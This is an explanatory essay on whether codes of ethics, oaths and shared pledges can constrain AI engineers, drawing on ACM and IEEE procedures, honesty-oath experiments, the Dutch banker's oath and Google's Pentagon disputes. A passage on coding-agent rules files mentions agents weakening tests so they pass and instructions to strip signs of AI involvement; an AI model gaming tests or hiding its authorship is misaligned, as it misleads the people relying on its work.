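# Can codes of ethics or oaths constrain AI engineers?

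## What the codes and oaths say, and who enforces them

Codes of ethics for AI engineers are rules of conduct that professional societies publish for people who build software. The two best-known come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also writes technical standards. Since 2018 several technologists, doctors and academics have proposed adding an oath like the Hippocratic oath that many medical students recite. Some people expect a code or an oath to change what individual engineers decide to build. Others place more hope in promises that many engineers sign together, because a group can refuse an employer more safely than one person can. Sceptics of both ideas think only a licence, or some other power outside the company, can bind engineers.

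People doubt that codes of ethics can constrain AI engineers because, in most countries, a person can train and sell an AI model without passing an exam or joining a register. Few employers ask whether an applicant belongs to a professional society. An AI engineer who breaks the ACM's code can therefore keep working, whereas a surgeon who loses a medical licence must stop operating.

Four kinds of commitment come up in this debate. A code of ethics is a professional society's written statement of how its members should act, and the society can discipline members who ignore it. An oath is a personal promise about conduct, spoken or signed, usually on entering a job or profession, and there may be no institution to enforce it. A pledge is a public promise, signed by many people, to do or refuse to do one specific thing, for example never to work on autonomous weapons. Licensing legally restricts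 certain work to people approved by an authority, which can withdraw its approval. AI engineers have no such licence, though *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes one for those who build commercial AI products.

### The ACM Code

ACM has had a code since 1966. The current version dates from June 2018, replaced one from 1992, and has four parts (ACM, 2018). The first sets out general ethical principles, including honesty, fairness, privacy and avoiding harm. The second covers professional responsibilities such as competence, review and security. The third covers leadership and applies to anyone with influence over a team, whatever their job title. The fourth is short and covers compliance. Throughout the code, the public good is "the paramount consideration".

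Principle 1.2, "Avoid harm", matters most for AI. It defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". If a system causes unintended harm, the people responsible must undo or reduce it as far as they can. If the harm is a deliberate part of the system, they must ensure it is ethically justified. The principle also requires professionals to report any sign of a risk that might lead to harm. If leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. The engineer must first assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do damage. A separate principle on confidentiality lets a professional disclose secrets that are evidence of a breach of the law, of an organisation's rules or of the Code, but only to appropriate authorities. But ACM cannot release anyone from a confidentiality agreement with an employer, so an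 engineer who relies on that exception bears the legal risk alone.

Principle 2.5 comes closest to an AI rule, calling for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, its makers must keep reassessing them as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Read strictly, this covers most large language models, because their developers keep finding abilities and faults after release.

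The drafters wanted the Code to guide deliberation, not to be read as strictly as a statute. They explained in Communications of the ACM that their second draft replaced "moral imperatives" with the less prescriptive "ethical principles" because they did not want to issue rules for people to follow unthinkingly. They turned down requests for exact definitions of "harm" and "public good". They also declined to add provisions on artificial intelligence, because engineers could derive these from the general principles and supporting materials are easier to update than the Code. The duty to report, however, became more demanding. In the second draft it covered risks of "serious personal or social harm", and the final version dropped the qualifiers before "harm".

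One of the fictional cases that ACM published with the Code illustrates how much room the principles leave. A security team writes a worm to destroy the servers of a web host that shelters criminals and ignores every request to stop. The worm is designed to break into another company's machines and damage data, but ACM judged its aim consistent with the Code, provided the team limits how much innocent customers are harmed. An engineer can use the Code to think through a problem, and Andrew McNamara and colleagues tested in a 2018 experiment whether reading it alters decisions. The Code is harder for a disciplinary panel to apply, because almost any accused member could build a defence from the same principles.

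### What follows a complaint to ACM

Under the enforcement procedure that ACM had online in August 2022, a complainant starts by filling out a form that identifies the provisions a member allegedly broke and sets out the facts. The deadline is normally 180 days after the event. Harm from a software product can easily take longer than that to appear, but the chair of ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics may allow late complaints.

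The chair reviews the complaint and can drop it if it lacks facts, falls outside the policy or looks malicious. The chair and ACM's chief executive may also decline or postpone a case if another organisation has a larger interest in it, or if a court or government is already handling it. A complaint about a widely used AI product would often meet one of these last two conditions.

If the case continues, ACM can offer the member a remedy straight away or open a preliminary inquiry, which it tries to finish within six months. Staff or committee members interview both sides, read documents and consult experts if needed. The chair then talks to the chief executive, decides whether the member violated the Code and recommends a sanction. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion and include counselling, community service, suspension and bans on attending conferences, volunteering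 or publishing.

A member who disputes the outcome gets a hearing before either three randomly chosen members of the Council, ACM's governing body, or the full Council. The full Council must decide whether the violation more likely than not took place, whether it shows a lack of integrity or gives other reasonable cause for action, and what the sanction should be. Each decision needs the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, cast by secret ballot, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. A three-person panel needs two votes.

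In 2022 ACM's president decided appeals, but ACM now sends them to an Appeals Committee, which expects new material or other substantive information that might alter the result. The committee's charter also refers to a "decision subcommittee" that does not appear in the 2022 procedure, so the hearing stage may have changed as well.

ACM keeps the proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can. It may announce the result of a Council vote to its members, but a witness or complainant who talks about a case risks having a complaint filed against them. Only members have procedural protections such as the right to a hearing. The Code addresses every computing professional, but ACM can discipline those who never joined only by barring them from its events and publications.

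A committee that ACM had set up to reconsider its secrecy reported in Communications of the ACM in early 2023 that ACM received five to ten complaints a year under the Code, of which two to five were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM also received about 100 complaints a year about publications, such as plagiarism. The committee's examples of serious misconduct were harassment and the manipulation of peer review, and the summaries in ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* concern offences such as self-plagiarism and undeclared conflicts of interest. Neither source describes a member disciplined for building harmful software. ACM could have handled such a case secretly, but a punishment that nobody hears about does little to deter others.

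ACM's ethicists never emphasized punishment much. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the 2018 Code, recalled in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 version, but "it didn't happen a lot." Under the 2018 Code, the aim was to talk to people and help them repair what they had done.

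How much expulsion matters depends on where a person works. According to SIGCHI, ACM's special interest group on human-computer interaction, sanctions can bar someone from attending ACM events, publishing in ACM venues, reviewing papers, holding volunteer posts or receiving awards, in some cases for life. That is a heavy penalty for an academic computer scientist, whose career depends on conference papers. An AI company engineer whose job does not require membership loses only a subscription and access to some conferences. The employer may never find out, because ACM records sanctions in a database that only its officers, conference chairs and editors can consult, and even they do not learn what the person did. The disclosure committee's 2023 draft would have let ACM inform an employer in serious cases, but a law firm advised that the draft as a whole carried a "significant" risk of defamation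 claims.

### IEEE's route through the design process

IEEE's Code of Ethics is far shorter, with ten commitments on a single page. Members agree "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to strive for ethical design, to protect privacy and to disclose dangers promptly. In April 2021, IEEE overhauled its handling of complaints, creating one central place to report misconduct and new rules on mediation, judgment, appeal and sanctions (*IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations*, The Institute, 2021). Like ACM's sanctions, IEEE's do not affect anyone's right to work.

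IEEE has put more of its effort into the design process. In 2019 it published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report of nearly 300 pages with eight general principles for autonomous and intelligent systems, including human rights, transparency and accountability. In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Nikolaos Siafakas, a lung specialist at the University of Crete, objected that such documents, including ACM's and IEEE's, did not explain how to put their principles into practice. An IEEE working group had been working on that problem since 2016, and its standard, IEEE 7000, came out in September 2021. IEEE (2021) describes the standard as a set of processes for tracing ethical values from the first concept of a system through to its requirements and design. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, shows that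 each process has defined activities, inputs and outputs.

Suppose a hospital orders an AI system to decide which discharged patients a nurse should phone first. A team that follows IEEE 7000 starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, what data it will use, and what happens to a patient it ranks low. The team then asks patients, relatives and nurses what they care about, and ranks the answers. Fairness to people who rarely see a doctor might come near the top, because their sparse records could make them look healthier than they are. If so, the team writes an ethical value requirement that no patient may wait longer because the hospital knows little about them. Engineers turn that into testable system requirements, perhaps that the software flags every sparse record for a nurse to read and reports these patients' waiting times each month. Next they look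 for ways the system could still fail to meet the ethical requirement, such as a busy nurse dismissing the flags, and add a safeguard. The finished file, known in the standard as a case for ethics, lets an outsider trace the value from the interviews to the code.

Unlike the ACM Code, this gives an engineer a list of documents whose absence a colleague or an auditor can notice. But the standard is voluntary and addresses organisations. A lone engineer cannot interview patients or rank values on the company's behalf if the managers are not interested. The process also does not determine the result. A firm could elicit values conscientiously, rank speed above fairness, document the choice and ship the product.

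### The proposed oaths

The recent run of oath proposals began with *The Future Computed*, a short book of January 2018 in which Brad Smith and Harry Shum of Microsoft asked whether coders might one day take a Hippocratic oath. They thought it could make sense but did not draft one. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote one that March, adapting a modern medical oath almost line by line. The doctor's promise to remember the sick human being behind the fever chart became the AI practitioner's promise to keep in mind the people behind the "dry data, mere zeros and ones", as VentureBeat (2018) quoted it. Etzioni wanted universities to make students recite the oath before graduation. Breaking it later would carry no penalty, since universities do not revoke a degree because a graduate builds a harmful system.

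Siafakas's own oath, which students would take at graduation or on receiving a licence to practise, is the most demanding. The scientist swears to prevent corrupt practices "even if my life is in danger" and never to use AI to develop lethal weapons. Siafakas suggests that a person who breaks the oath could lose the right to work in AI, but no authority currently grants that right, so none can remove it. Siafakas also concedes that personal responsibility is not enough without regulatory bodies and, eventually, an international treaty.

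Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, revived the idea after watching her son recite the medical oath. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes nine promises called the "Hinton Oath", after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. One promise is, "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." This is more specific than most lines in these texts. Taken literally, it forbids releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Suskind presents the text as a starting point for people who know the field better, and doesn't name a body to administer it or a consequence for breaking it.

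The Oxford Oath has the most organisation behind it. The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) drafted it over a year of round-table talks and an invitation-only workshop at the university. The participants OCTAI lists are mostly academics, many of them theologians, with a few people from industry. The oath has a religious and a secular version, and people take it before witnesses. One promise in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* is "I will make my work governable and an enabler of proper human judgement", which engineers could keep in many incompatible ways. The accompanying letter addresses the case that matters most here, a conflict between conscience and the demands of the job. Its signatories promise only to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience", and they acknowledge that people differ widely in their power to speak out.

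OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI* is open for signature and shows 97 confirmed signatories. The letter mentions no sanction, and OCTAI has not yet set up a formal way to take the oath. The organisers plan to ask AI scientists and engineers, over time, how well the oath is working in their practice.

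## The case that a code or oath changes individual decisions

Software engineers make many choices that nobody else reviews, such as which user data to log, how long to hunt for a rare fault, or whether to mention a weak test result. A code or an oath could plausibly influence these choices even if engineers aren't selfish. People sometimes act badly because they never notice that a situation raises a moral question. Many theories of moral decision-making begin with this awareness, as Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues explain in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025).

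The strongest version of this argument is that a commitment makes people decide what is right before they are under pressure, and reminds them of it when they have to choose. An engineer who has promised to report every known fault has less room to justify staying silent about one the night before a launch.

Early experiments gave some support to the idea that a code changes individual decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) cites six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect. All eight used simulated decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill knew of no earlier test of the ACM Code on software developers, so they ran one.

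### Reading the ACM Code

They ran a vignette study, in which people read short scenarios and say what they would do. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals, most of them over 40. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer and worked through 11 scenarios, most of which came from ethical questions programmers had posted on an online forum. In one, the developer could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure.

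McNamara and colleagues told about half of the participants that the company's culture rested on the ACM Code, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. Their answers did not differ significantly from the other group's on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the Code did not change this result.

But the other half also read about ethics before the first scenario. They were told that the company's culture rested on "strong ethical standards", so the experiment compared the Code with a general reminder. If any reminder helps, both groups may have answered better than people who had read neither message, but the experiment included no such group. The result is still unfavorable for ACM, because several pages of principles had no detectable effect beyond that of a three-word phrase.

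The samples were also small. In the vignette on collecting user data, 15 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code (31%) chose the first option, compared with 22 of the 56 who did not see it (39%). The gap is about 9 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 18. That result is consistent with the Code reducing this choice by 27 points, increasing it by 9, or having no effect. The widest gap among the professionals was 21 points, on a vignette about intellectual property, and even that was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A code that changed one decision in ten would matter a great deal across a profession, but a single vignette with samples this small would probably not detect it.

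One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when the software detected an inspection. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write the test-evading software, and 21 of those 42 had seen the Code. A smaller share of the students, 12 of 63, said they would write it. When the researchers asked afterwards about news stories, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of those 19 had said they would write the software.

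McNamara and colleagues suggest that a memorable case may influence engineers more than a list of principles does. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign which participants knew about the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, and a student who had just refused to write the software may have been more likely to recall the scandal as a reason. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, which is too few for a comparison.

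All of these answers were stated intentions. Participants could say they would stay late without giving up an evening, or refuse to write cheating software without risking their jobs. The researchers chose this method partly because the people they interviewed beforehand did not want to discuss their own ethical decisions.

### Promises about a single act

Experiments on oaths have measured what people do when they can make money by lying, and their results are more encouraging. The largest is Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. The researchers recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States for an online game about tax. Players earned income by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they reported, so underreporting left them with more money. Some players took no oath, and the others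 took one of 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed and selected.

Ten of the oaths significantly raised compliance (the share of their real income that people reported), by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect, so wording mattered a lot. IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, a summary from the business school of one of the researchers, describes which wordings worked. The most effective oath named the exact behavior, honestly reporting the income from the sorting task. The second most effective stated that misreporting income was forbidden. Oaths that appealed to people's morality or their responsibility to others did surprisingly little, perhaps because players were alone at a screen and had nobody to impress.

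Two of the oaths, including the most effective one, worked better when people retyped them instead of ticking a box. An oath also seemed to work better when people took it just before the report rather than before the sorting task, though that difference could be due to chance. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, so a committee drafting an oath may not be able to tell how well it will work.

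Oaths work partly because other people know about them. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, had players act as financial advisers. An adviser looked at three cards, each with an even chance of having a star, and reported the number of stars to an investor. More stars meant a better chance that the investment would pay off. The adviser earned money whenever the investor invested, whether or not the investment paid off, and so had a reason to exaggerate.

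About 10% of advisers told the truth throughout when they took no oath. This rose to about 40% when advisers swore to be truthful but knew that investors had not heard of the oath, and to about 75% when investors knew about it. The share of advisers who told lies that the cards could never expose fell from 87% with no oath to 23% with an oath that investors knew about.

These are large effects on real choices, but in both games the honest answer was obvious and people gave it within minutes of promising to. An engineer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release can't simply look up the answer. The people who rely on an AI model also don't usually know which engineers trained it or what those engineers swore to do.

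### The Dutch banker's oath

The Netherlands has tried an oath across its banking industry. After the 2008 crisis, a committee recommended that bank managers sign a statement of integrity. In April 2012 the finance minister proposed an oath for everyone who works at a bank. Since January 2015 Dutch law has required employees to swear and sign it at a ceremony that their employer arranges. They promise, among other things, to weigh the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society, and in doing so to "make the customer's interests central".

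The Dutch banker's oath has an independent body to implement it, the Foundation for Banking Ethics Enforcement, which the proposed AI oaths lack. Employees who break the oath are personally accountable, whatever happens to their bank. The oath applies to Dutch bankers whether or not they join a professional society.

*The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) reports an audit study of sworn advisers, a field experiment in which trained testers pose as ordinary customers and record how staff treat them. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 51 testers visited 201 branches of two large banks. Each said they wanted to buy an €8,000 car, had €12,000 in savings with no other plans for it, and were considering a loan. Buying the car from savings would have left €4,000, more than the reserve of about €3,800 that the Dutch budgeting institute advised, so a loan would only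 have added interest and fees. Advisers could not legally earn commission on the loan, but selling it could help them meet targets or win promotion.

A third of the testers just asked for advice. Another third first said they had heard that every bank employee takes an oath, and asked what it was for. The rest did not mention the oath, but complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients and asked how the adviser's bank protected its clients' interests. After each visit, the tester rated separately how strongly the adviser had recommended the loan and the savings.

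Of the advisers asked neither question, 46.3% favored the needless loan. That fell to 29.9% after the question about the oath and to 35.8% after the question about clients' interests, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Weitzel and Kirchler infer that a reminder of the oath has more effect than a general reminder of clients' interests. With 67 visits in each group, there are too few data to support that, and the 6-point difference between the two reminders could easily be chance. Even the 16-point drop after the oath question has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

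Since every adviser had sworn the oath, the experiment measured the effect of a reminder rather than the oath itself. Nearly half of the advisers who got no reminder steered the customer towards the bank's product, even though they had promised to put the customer first and were legally required to do so. That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that the effect of a swearing-in ceremony will last.

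It is also unclear why the reminder worked. Kingsuwankul and colleagues point out that explaining the oath's purpose may prompt moral reflection, but that advisers may also fear a complaint from a customer who knows about the oath. A customer who asks about professional rules may simply seem harder to fool. Weitzel and Kirchler cite an earlier audit study in which testers who appeared financially sophisticated got better advice. If fear of a complaint explains most of the effect, the Dutch result is better evidence for outside enforcement than for the promise.

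A study of Dutch accountants by Heese and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of a promise. It compared companies whose chief financial officer had to take a new integrity pledge with companies whose chief financial officer did not. The first group came to rely less on discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter their profits. The study therefore measured actual conduct with real money at stake. However, accountants belong to a profession that requires an oath before they may practise, and AI engineers do not.

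### What an AI oath would need

By these standards, most of the proposed AI oaths have the wrong form. Oren Etzioni and Nikolaos Siafakas would have students swear at graduation, perhaps years before the decision the oath is meant to influence. Etzioni's promise to remember the people behind the data is a kind of moral appeal that had little effect in the tax game. The Oxford Oath has witnesses, which may help, but its promise of "governable" work names no particular act. Dana Suskind's promise not to create uncontrollable tools comes closer to the wording that worked.

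The evidence supports a narrower oath than any of these. Before a release, the engineer who ran the safety tests might type out, "I have reported every test that this model failed." Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers behind the tax game, told IESE Insight that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that is difficult to verify, as internal test results often are. Such an oath could make the report more honest, but it would have much less effect on the decision whether to build the model at all, because people can disagree about that without lying.

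Engineers already write concrete rules of this kind, though they address them to software. AI coding agents, which now write much of the code that engineers used to write by hand, take standing instructions from text files kept with a project. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, October 2026) examined 40,079 such files from public projects and found statements matching a principle of AI ethics in 39.4% of them, although some of these statements may be no more than good engineering practice.

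Most of the statements are rules about workflow. Developers tell the agent to get a person's approval before deleting anything, to keep passwords out of the code, or not to weaken a test so that it passes. These rules are as specific as the best oath in the tax game, but they mostly concern the people working on the project. In 93 files with instructions on fairness, the researchers found rules about translation and accessibility for disabled users but none about bias or discrimination. Of 15 files on crediting AI for its work, six included instructions to remove any sign of AI involvement.

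Whether agents obey these instructions is untested. Developers can also use permission settings and automatic checks to block forbidden actions outright. Gao and colleagues found that such mechanisms, together with files that connect agents to outside tools, made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files. Nearly all the rest were written instructions.

### Whether ethics teaching carries over into work

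Specific rules cover only the situations someone thought of in advance. University ethics courses are meant to teach the judgment engineers need in other situations, and they last for weeks, whereas McNamara's participants saw the Code once. There is fair evidence that courses change how students think. For example, *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that computing students who had taken an ethics course felt more able to make a difference.

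Foster-Hanson and colleagues compared 67 students who had taken an ethics course with 315 similar students who had not. The course covered moral theory, cases of harm and role-play of software development. Students rated how strongly they saw ethical issues in a set of product scenarios on a seven-point scale, and those from the course averaged 5.77, compared with 5.20 for the others. Students from the course also said they would give more weight to society's goals and less to their employer's. The researchers do not claim that the course caused these differences. They had planned to test students before and after the course, but only 33 of those who took it completed both surveys, and students who choose an ethics course may care more about ethics to begin with. They also wonder whether students will keep to these priorities as employees "with bills to pay".

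Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*, asked students on industrial and research placements about short ethics units in their computer science courses. The results suggest that the units helped students handle ethical situations at work, but the evidence is self-reported.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) examined a decision with consequences, where to apply for a first job. It surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that teach ethics in some form. Of six factors that might matter in a job, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last. Some had applied to a company linked to something that troubled them, such as military work or invasions of privacy. When the researchers showed them examples of what the company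 had done, only 55% said this made them less likely to apply. Many blamed a bad job market, and one said they would have taken "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

These results don't prove that the teaching failed, because the survey had no group of untaught students, who might have cared even less. The most direct test of whether ethics training changes conduct again comes from banking. Weitzel and Kirchler describe an earlier study in which a Dutch bank's advisers took an ethics course and testers then visited them with a similar story about a loan. The training had no detectable effect on the advice. For computer scientists, the link between teaching and conduct remains unproven. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (November 2026), which argues for more such teaching, lists among its open questions whether students apply ethical reasoning in later technical courses.

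*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51. Most said their personal values strongly influenced how they developed software, within limits set by their employers, money and regulation. Those limits can be tight. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners, and 38% of those who answered the question had been asked to work on software they considered unethical. Of those who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, a quarter could rarely or never intervene. An oath might help such a person recognise the problem, but it gives them no power to fix it.

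Engineers may also underestimate how many of their peers share their concerns. In the job-search survey, 30% of respondents were concerned about their work serving military purposes, but they estimated that only 17% of their field felt the same. The gap was wider on privacy. When Abdalla and colleagues asked about working for a company known to violate privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but only 1% thought this was the prevailing view in their field. An oath that each engineer takes privately does not correct that impression.

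## The case that shared pledges help engineers refuse their employers

Engineers who think they are alone in objecting to a project are unlikely to refuse to work on it. A public pledge shows them who else objects, and it makes refusal harder for the employer to work around. A company can replace one engineer, but replacing several hundred who have all promised the same thing takes months, and some of them will go to competitors. The company also risks embarrassment if it pushes ahead, because customers, journalists and job applicants can read the list of names. Signing together protects the engineers too, since firing hundreds of people for keeping a promise attracts far more attention than firing one.

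On this view, engineers already know what they object to but lack bargaining power, so it matters little whether a pledge improves their judgment.

An early example was the Never Again pledge of December 2016. Donald Trump had talked during his campaign about registering Muslims, and nearly 3,000 technology workers promised not to help build government databases that would target people by race, religion or national origin. They said they would resign if their employers insisted. No Muslim registry followed in Trump's first term, so nobody found out how many would have resigned.

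Google provides a better test. Its employees protested against Pentagon contracts in 2018 and again in 2026, with opposite results.

### Google in 2018 and 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google helped it detect and identify objects. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to end the work because "Google should not be in the business of war", as Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. A dozen people resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition. On 1 June an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not seek to extend the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later Google published principles that ruled out AI weapons designed to injure people, though it said it would keep working with militaries in other ways.

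The Maven letter was strictly a petition rather than a pledge, because the signers asked Pichai to cancel the project but did not promise to stop work if he refused. The resignations made it easier to believe that more people would leave.

The protest had effects for years. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory until June 2026, writes that the new principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018 (Turner, 2026). Turner also quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven.

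But Google owned the principles and could change them without asking anyone who had signed the letter. It removed the promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai. They urged him to reject all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". At 4 p.m. that day, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified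 Military Work* (2026). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind researcher who said the letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures.

Under the contract, Google's AI is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any safety filter that blocks a lawful use.

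A Google spokesperson defended the contract, telling the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI firms, and named logistics, cybersecurity and diplomatic translation among the uses (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The spokesperson called providing access to Google's commercial models on standard terms a responsible approach, and said the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis had already argued, in an interview that Turner quotes, that AI companies needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and democratic values might not win out. Many engineers may agree with him. A pledge gives those who disagree more power, whether or not they are right.

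Current and former employees told Nolan that staff had less leverage than in 2018, partly because their jobs were less secure. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened workers' influence, and that companies now think AI might replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to push back.

Organising had also become harder. The same former employee said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff had not heard of the 2026 letter, or even of the contract, because Google never clearly told them about it. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, tried to raise Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, but a senior manager refused to put it on a team meeting's agenda. Liguori then shared news articles in internal channels, and says that Google used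 a policy on aggressive language to delete those containing the word "genocide" (Breese, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026).

Nolan also points out that by then OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had agreed to similar terms, so Google could present the contract as normal for the industry.

All three explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to show which mattered most. The 2026 letter had a quarter as many signatures as the Maven letter, from a workforce that had roughly doubled. That could reflect fear and closed mailing lists, or less opposition. Timing may have mattered too, because the Maven signers were opposing a contract that was already public, while the 2026 signers had only hours to act.

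The government was also applying far more pressure than in 2018, when Google stood to lose a contract and some goodwill. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply chain risk" for refusing the same terms. Even 4,000 signatures might not have outweighed that threat.

Protest may also work better against a specific weapon than against general access to a model. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. People at Google can assess a drone swarm because they know what it is for, but they can't assess a classified use that the Pentagon doesn't disclose.

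Public pressure had some effect on OpenAI. Its Pentagon deal led to dissent among staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. This supports the idea that companies fear embarrassment, though customers may have influenced Altman more than employees did.

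### The pledge on autonomous weapons

Some people at Google went further than a petition and signed a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, announced the pledge in July 2018, by which time more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* lists Google DeepMind as an organisation, Hassabis, his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist. Dozens of less senior Google and DeepMind engineers also signed.

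Specific oaths worked better than vague ones in the tax experiment. This pledge is fairly specific about the weapons but much less so about what counts as supporting them. It also does not cover what signatories should do if their employer breaks the promise, or who decides whether that has happened.

Turner thought the pledge could still stop the Pentagon contract, but not because of the number of engineers who would leave. He expected the loss of 100 research engineers to have little effect on Google. Pichai could also split a large group by offering its senior members retention bonuses. Once a few accepted, the others would stay because they would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. This is a serious objection to the whole case for shared pledges, because a company will pay the most to keep the people whose departure would hurt it most.

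So Turner concentrated on Dean, who co-led the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking him to do everything possible to stop a deal that crossed their red lines. Dean also signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. According to the New York Times, the Google signatures on that brief made some officials more worried that the company might back out of a contract again.

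In March Turner had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean head a body to review military contracts. The idea went no further. Turner then sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight rules, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Google signed a few weeks later.

Turner argued that signatories who stayed were breaking their word, because they were helping to build AI for a military that wants autonomous weapons, at a company that had given up its power to restrict how the military used its AI. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he gave them three honest options: explain how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold it, or leave.

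A signatory could reply that selling access to a general-purpose model is not support for autonomous weapons. The contract does not include any, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said current large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone. Turner answers that a company can't escape responsibility by agreeing not to know what its customer does. But if support includes any sale that might help a weapons programme, the pledge would also rule out selling the Pentagon cloud storage or office software. If only purpose-built weapons count, a company could supply a model that picks targets and still claim to have kept its promise. The text does not define a line between these readings, so each signatory can choose the one that suits them.

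Another reply is that people who stay keep their influence. Hassabis told a biographer that being "at the table" lets you help decide safety issues when they come up. Turner responds that the contract contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns, so that influence had achieved little on the issue where it should have mattered most. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The withdrawal from the drone contest also suggests that internal objections sometimes succeed. Still, outsiders can't check how much influence someone has in private, so anyone who would rather not resign can easily use this defence.

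Turner infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least some binding terms. That inference is weak, since Pichai might have thought a fight with the Pentagon was worse than losing Dean, or might not have believed the threat.

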